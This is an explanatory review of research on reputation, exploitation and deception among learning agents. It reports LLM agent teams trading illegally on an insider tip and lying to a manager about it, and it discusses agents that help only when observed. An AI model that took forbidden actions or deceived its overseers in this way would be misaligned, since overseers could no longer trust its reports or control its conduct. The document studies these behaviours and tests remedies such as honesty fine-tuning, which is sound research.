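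Under a norm called stern judging, an agent earns a good label by helping a good partner or refusing to help a bad one. Evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation in these conditions. But agents trained with ordinary Q-learning cooperated hardly more than they did under a norm that labelled everyone bad. When the researchers raised the benefit from 5 to 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

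A good label benefits an agent only if other agents act on it. If they ignore labels and never help, an agent can't gain by helping, so it is also an equilibrium for every agent to refuse. Agents also behave erratically early in training, so their labels predict their behavior poorly.

Anastassacos and colleagues solved this by adding fixed agents that help anyone with a good label and nobody else. Once these made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably cooperated. The payoffs explain this threshold. Helping a good partner lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and earns it a good label for the next encounter. If only the fixed agents respond to labels, that label raises its payoff by 5 with a probability equal to their share of the population. At 20%, the expected gain is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the payoff given up by helping.

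The researchers also tried rewarding each agent partly for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to as much as 75%, but some agents learned to help those labelled good while others helped those labelled bad. The labels had no built-in meaning, and the extra reward didn't help agents agree on what they meant.

Cooperation was even harder when agents had to assign the labels themselves, because they got no reward for judging accurately. Without intervention, they learned to refuse everyone. When fixed agents made up half of the population, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Adding the reward for doing well against oneself raised it to 80%, and agents usually settled on a simpler norm in which helping earned a good label and refusing earned a bad one.

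### How reputation rewards impression management

In a working reputation system, agents learn to do whatever earns a good label. Under stern judging, an agent loses its good label when it helps a partner with a bad one, so Anastassacos and colleagues' learners became selective about whom they helped. This was impression management but not deception, because the labels reflected what agents had done, apart from about one error in a thousand.

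Agents have less incentive to mislead when they can't tell which encounters are observed. Suppose observers see only half of all encounters, and everyone else helps agents with good labels. Helping lowers an agent's reward by 1 and brings nothing in return when nobody is watching. If agents can tell when they are being watched, training would favour helping only then, and their labels would overstate their generosity. If they can't tell, helping a good partner brings an expected 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and remains worthwhile.

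The success of the flattering liar in Enßlin and colleagues' reputation game suggests that labels based on what agents say are easier to manipulate than labels based on what they do. A reputation system can remove some deception by recording conduct, but it can also reward deception because it gives agents a reason to influence the record.

The choice of norm also determines who benefits. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) studied Q-learners split into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 10. Stern judging produced high cooperation and similar payoffs for both groups. But when stern judging applied only within groups, and the norm between groups was "helping is good, refusing is bad", often only the majority benefited.

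Stern judging worked much better for Smit and Santos than for Anastassacos and colleagues at the same benefit-to-cost ratio. One possible reason is that Smit and Santos credited the help an agent received to that agent's own previous action, which connects good conduct more directly to its reward. Their study measured cooperation and fairness, not honesty, so it can't show whether agents would try to earn good labels by deception.

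### Choosing partners

Agents that can choose their partners can avoid those with bad records. The extra reward that Anastassacos and colleagues used has a similar effect in theory, because rewarding a strategy for doing well against itself is like making agents more likely to meet others with the same strategy. If such matching makes a cooperator's chance of meeting another cooperator higher than a defector's by $r$, cooperating yields more reward than defecting when $5r>1$. This inequality has the same form as the one for kin selection, with similarity of strategy in place of shared genes.

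Real partner choice also requires agents to recognise a good partner. If they judge candidates by reliable records, an agent caught lying loses future work, as in the bidder example. Choosing candidates by what they say about themselves can reward exaggeration, as may have happened with El and Zou's simulated customers. To separate these effects, researchers could train one copy of each seller with buyers who see only its pitches and another with buyers who see only its past deliveries, then count the false claims when both copies write pitches for new buyers.

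### Payments that agents can refuse

An agent can also exploit another by paying for its help and then stopping. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's dissertation, tested this with the agents that Yang and colleagues designed to send each other rewards. It compares an agent's return $G_{\text{pay}}$ in a group with payments to its return $G_{\text{alone}}$ when agents learn independently:

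$$e=\max(0,\;G_{\text{alone}}-G_{\text{pay}})$$

In this version of the lever-and-door game, leaving through the door earned only 1.1 instead of 10, while pulling the lever still reduced an agent's score by 1. Independent learners stayed where they were and scored 0. With payments, one agent learned to collect the reward at the door while the other pulled the lever, and the other kept pulling it after the payments stopped. Without payments, the agent pulling the lever scores −1, so its exploitation is 1.

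As with the deceptive gifts described earlier, the recipient kept pulling the lever as though it were still worthwhile. Payments reduced the sender's reward, so training favoured ending them once the recipient would pull the lever without them. The sender didn't need to plan this or make a false promise.

Chelărescu then gave agents an action that rejects incoming payments. Exploitation fell, but cooperation also ended, and both agents finished near 0. The game may have made this outcome especially likely. A fair payment has to be at least 1 to cover the recipient's cost and at most 1.1 for the sender to gain, which leaves little room for agreement. The sender also lost the payment when the recipient rejected it, which discouraged further offers. Testing a larger reward at the door would show whether agents can agree on a payment when there is more to share.

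The remedy prevented one kind of exploitation by ending the relationship that made it possible, but it wouldn't protect an agent that pays too much. In the river-cleaning game, one agent's return was about 100 and the other's about −60, while independent learners each got about 5. The losing agent was making the payments, so a right to refuse to accept payments wouldn't have helped it.

### Shared rewards and loyalty to a team

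Sharing rewards removes much of the benefit of misleading a teammate. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, only the self-interested newcomer sent false messages, including some about its goal. But sharing rewards doesn't guarantee honesty, since Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates sometimes invented evidence to persuade their own side. Sharing rewards can also let greedy partners exploit agents, a weakness that Advantage Alignment reduced.

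A team with a shared goal may also have a reason to mislead outsiders. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated investment firm. An agent receives a secret tip about a merger, decides whether to trade on it illegally and reports to a manager, who asks whether the agent knew about the merger in advance. In the team version, one agent gathers information, a second recommends a strategy, and a third makes the trade and writes the report. No prompt tells them to use the tip or hide it.

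Across seven open models, single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. The share of all runs in which agents kept up a false story under questioning rose from 31.0% for single agents to 62.2% for teams. About 91% of illegal trades led to a deceptive report for both single agents and teams, so the increase came mainly from teams making more of these trades. The deception was directed at the manager, so it isn't evidence that teammates misled each other.

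### Correcting the models afterwards

Onyame and colleagues then tested a remedy that left the incentive unchanged. They fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie, none of which involved insider trading. In teams, illegal trades fell from 68% of runs to 37%, and persistent deception fell from 62% to 30%.

Their second step, called PACT, uses a smaller model from the same family that has already had honesty training. The model being corrected writes its own answers, and at each token the method compares its probabilities $\pi$ with the smaller model's probabilities $\pi_w$:

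$$D=\sum_v \pi(v)\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_w(v)}$$

Training reduces this difference. Suppose the only possible continuations are a denial and an admission. If the larger model gives the denial a probability of 0.8 and the smaller one gives it 0.1, $D$ is 1.36. Lowering the larger model's probability to 0.2 reduces $D$ to 0.04.

PACT reduced persistent deception in teams from 30% to 15%, while scores on three standard tests of other abilities fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. Its second step didn't help everywhere. In one test where detection was likely, teams in which agents spoke in a fixed order made illegal trades in 20% of runs after both steps, up from 15% after the first alone, and persistent deception rose from 12% to 14%. Both increases could be due to chance.

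These results are better evidence of real improvement than results from a test that reuses the training measure. Training did not include the trading scenario or its judge, so the models could not have learned what that judge would miss. More careful wording also can't lower the number of trades.

The training mainly reduced illegal trading and did much less to make teams admit to the illegal trades they still made. After the first step, about 86% of the remaining illegal trades still led to a deceptive report, compared with 91% before.

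Honesty training of this kind also doesn't remove any later incentive to deceive. If a company corrected a model and then resumed competitive training, successful lies would again earn reward. Researchers could put corrected and uncorrected copies through the same negotiation training and track false claims in both. If the corrected copies started out more honest but ended up lying as often as the uncorrected ones, the correction would only have delayed the deception.
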